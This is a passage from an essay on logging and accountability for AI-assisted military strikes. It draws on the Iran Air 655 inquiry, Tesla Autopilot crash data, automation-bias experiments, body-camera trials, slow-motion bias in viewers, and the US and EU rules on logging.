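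The Pentagon implicitly accepted some of this. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But he and Crowe said the crew's mistakes did not result from negligence, and the Navy disciplined nobody. Central Command had reported one administrative censure, but the secretary directed that it be withdrawn, in a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In 1990 the captain, Will Rogers, received the Legion of Merit for his service in command.

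The tapes corrected the public account in less than seven weeks but did not lead to punishment. That may have been fair to an operator who had seconds to act on a misleading report. The lack of punishment is harder to defend for whoever approved a system that could reassign a track number during an engagement, because the inquiry had no comparable tape of how they made that decision.

### When the maker holds the log

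The Navy owned the tapes of the Vincennes, but the records of a commercial product may belong to a company with a financial interest in what they show. Carmakers often collect detailed data from cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. After a crash, the maker may be able to announce that the driver's hands were off the wheel or that a foot was on the accelerator. Such a statement can be true and still mislead, because the log records the driver's actions just before the crash in detail but not the company's earlier decisions about how to keep drivers attentive or where to let the system operate.

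The moment a record captures also affects who appears responsible. In 2022 the US road safety regulator analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. A record of control only at the moment of impact would have shown the driver in charge, with no time to act. Since 2021 the regulator has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if driver assistance was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

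A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows the risk of letting a manufacturer control access to crash data. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla blamed him and said it did not have key crash data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the software had detected the parked car and failed to warn the driver. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

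In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. We can't know how the jurors would have decided without the recovered data, but until the expert found it, most of the available evidence was about what the driver had done.

A supplier of targeting software could have the same advantage. If only the supplier can read the full log, it can, without lying, release the record of the officer's 20-second approval and withhold the fact that the software had mislabelled 40 similar lorries that month. A contract that gives the armed force its own complete copy would remove much of the supplier's advantage over it, though both might still prefer to blame the officer.

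### Does expecting to answer for a decision make people check?

A log might also prevent mistakes if operators check the machine's advice more carefully when they know they may have to explain a decision. Psychologists have tested this with simulated flights.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, found that people check an automated aid poorly without such an incentive. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that told them when to respond, and they knew that it could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report six of the 100 events, students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still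 did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84, so removing it would not clearly have helped.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a flight simulation to test whether people made fewer errors when they expected to justify what they did. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission errors and followed bad advice less often. This supports holding operators to account, provided that their superiors ask about accuracy. An officer who expects questions only about how many targets the unit processed has a reason to check less.

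Later evidence is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more identification errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. However, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. An analysis after the fact suggested that performance depended on whether pilots already felt accountable for it. Pilots may be used to answering for their flying, so one more demand from an experimenter might add little. Military operators are probably more like pilots than like students.

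Merely reminding people of their responsibility seems to do little to make them check a system's recommendations. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. *Check the box!* also describes an earlier flight experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, which suggests that adding a second approver would not solve the problem.

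These experiments differ in how real the demand for an explanation was. An interview with an experimenter an hour later is harder to ignore than a sentence in the instructions, and a log that nobody normally reads is probably closer to the sentence. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation. Wilkins also noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, which matters because a strike officer may work with the same software for years.

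### Cameras on police officers

Police body cameras offer a longer test, with real uses of force and real complaints. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, followed officers in Washington, DC, for at least seven months. The police department randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most of them evidently used the cameras.

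The cameras had no significant effect on the use of force, complaints from the public or any other outcome the researchers measured. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

74 ± 1.96 × 87, or from 97 fewer to 245 more

Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons why their study might have missed a real effect. Officers without cameras often answered calls with officers who had them, but neither group's behaviour changed noticeably when the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have been deterring misconduct, but the cameras also made no difference at night, when fewer people would be filming. The cameras may have had no effect, perhaps because officers got used to them or forgot them during a confrontation.

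In São Paulo, by contrast, *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates that cameras reduced killings by the police by 51.8%. The evidence is weaker than in Washington because the police gave priority to units that killed more people, rather than choosing at random which units got cameras first. The researchers compared how killings changed in areas with and without cameras, and report that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. They found no sign that officers were avoiding work, since reports of thefts and domestic violence rose.

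Two features of the São Paulo program could explain the difference. Its cameras ran throughout each shift, whereas officers in Washington switched theirs on when a call began. São Paulo also required supervisors to review their subordinates' footage regularly. Its police had killed far more people to begin with, so there was much more room for improvement. The gains may not have lasted. The Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) links a later rise in killings to weaker political support for the cameras and the institutions around them.

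If review explains the São Paulo result, a strike log would have the most effect where a supervisor regularly examines ordinary approvals and asks officers about some of them. But the São Paulo police supervisors were enforcing limits on force, and a supervisor who wants more strikes could use the same log to find officers who approve too few.

### Changing behaviour to suit the record

People who know what a record measures can manipulate it without changing how they work. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. Respondents said some colleagues had become more careful about documenting their work. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes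 to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

This was one person's report in a survey of volunteers, so it shows that such things happen but not how often. The survey also relied on what people knew about their colleagues, and people who falsify records successfully are hard to notice.

Requiring a minimum review time could make strike logs worse evidence. An attendance rule discussed in *Accountability Capture* is a good model for this. Companies that track office visits by badge have found employees tapping in and leaving shortly afterwards, so Amazon began counting only visits of at least two hours. An armed force worried about 20-second approvals could similarly require every target to stay on screen for a minute. Officers under pressure could then open three targets at once and answer messages while they waited. The log would make all three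 reviews look careful, which would mislead a future investigator.

Tamper-evident storage would prevent someone from altering the time of an approval afterwards, but it would not prevent an officer from leaving the window open without looking, because every entry would still be accurate. Occasionally inserting test targets with known errors would be a better check, since an officer who isn't looking will miss them. Experimenters already do something similar when they give people wrong advice. The tests would need strict safeguards to ensure that nobody fired at a test target.

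### Watching the record afterwards

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead the people who judge it. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcasts of violent contact in American football. Viewers who watched in slow motion thought the act was more intentional than those who watched at normal speed did, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, they had that impression even when they knew how much time had passed.

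Showing the footage at both speeds does not fully solve the problem. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw both versions were still just under twice as likely to vote for a first-degree murder conviction, which requires premeditation.

Training may protect some viewers from slow motion's effect on judgments of intent. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* found no significant overall difference in how intentional elite football officials judged an act to be in slow motion and at normal speed. But in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees chose harsher penalties after slow-motion replays. Both results could hold if slow motion makes a tackle look more dangerous to referees but not more deliberate. Military investigators also have experience with video, but an officer appointed to investigate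 a strike may never have done so before, whereas a referee judges many tackles in a season.

Slow motion matters for strikes because investigators pause and replay footage that operators saw only once. Someone who pauses the video of the Kabul strike when a child is visible is very likely to think that the crew should have noticed. A written timeline could have a similar effect, because an investigator may spend an hour on 20 seconds of entries and come to feel that the officer had plenty of time. Nobody seems to have tested this. A sensible precaution would be for investigators to watch the feed at normal speed, on the same kind of screen and with the same other tasks as the operators, before they replay it or learn what the strike hit.

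No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of telemetry in a lethal task, real or simulated. The combat identification study comes closest, but it varied whether participants were accountable, not whether a machine recorded them. The body camera trial involved real force but no AI advice, and the slow-motion experiments studied judges rather than operators. An experiment on strikes would need to vary who could read the log, because an operator who expects only a software engineer to see it might behave differently from one who expects a prosecutor to. Other participants could then assign blame using the same logs, with and without the software's history.

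### What the rules require

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be "traceable", meaning the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This principle mainly concerns how a system was developed. A department could satisfy it with excellent design documents and still have no record of what an officer saw before approving a particular strike.

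The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, repeats the department's ethical principles for AI. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not list the events a weapon must log or say how long the logs must be kept. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it largely excludes software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not control a weapon. Those recommendations might matter most when investigators ask why an officer approved a target.

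Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

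Investigators could use those four items to answer many questions about a program that proposes people as targets, but the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that uses software to identify a suspect in a crowd may have to record which officers checked the match, while an army that uses similar software to choose whom to kill has no such duty under the Act. Member states could impose one themselves, but they would need to require storage for longer than six months, because the outdated entry behind the Minab strike was about a decade old.

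### Who may see the log

Armed forces have good reasons to keep strike logs secret. A log that shows how far away a sensor can recognise a lorry, or what score triggers a recommendation, would help an enemy avoid detection. Logs may also identify informants or the operator. But secrecy lets the force that carried out the strike release only the entries that support its account.

American military judges can partly deal with classified strike records by holding closed sessions and allowing summaries in place of the documents. A prosecutor could prove with a single page that an officer approved a target in 20 seconds. But to show that the software was often wrong, or that colleagues approved targets just as quickly with their commander's knowledge, the accused officer would need logs of many other strikes.

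Relatives of the dead usually have no access to the log, and they have little reason to accept an assurance that it supports the official account. Brandes cites work by Zhao and others showing that a record written only by the party under examination cannot establish that nothing is missing. Tamper-evident storage can reveal later changes but not an event that the system never recorded. A second, independent record helps, as the data from the USS Sides did, although the Sides belonged to the same navy as the ship under examination.

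One compromise would be to send a sealed copy of each log to an inspector outside the chain of command, who is cleared to read it and could publish findings without the technical details. The inspector could also examine a random sample of strikes that drew no complaint. This would work only if the inspector could open a log without permission from the commander whose decisions it covers, and if the government could not easily dismiss the inspector.

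Other governments have even less power to obtain the records. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The court never examined the tapes because the two countries settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.
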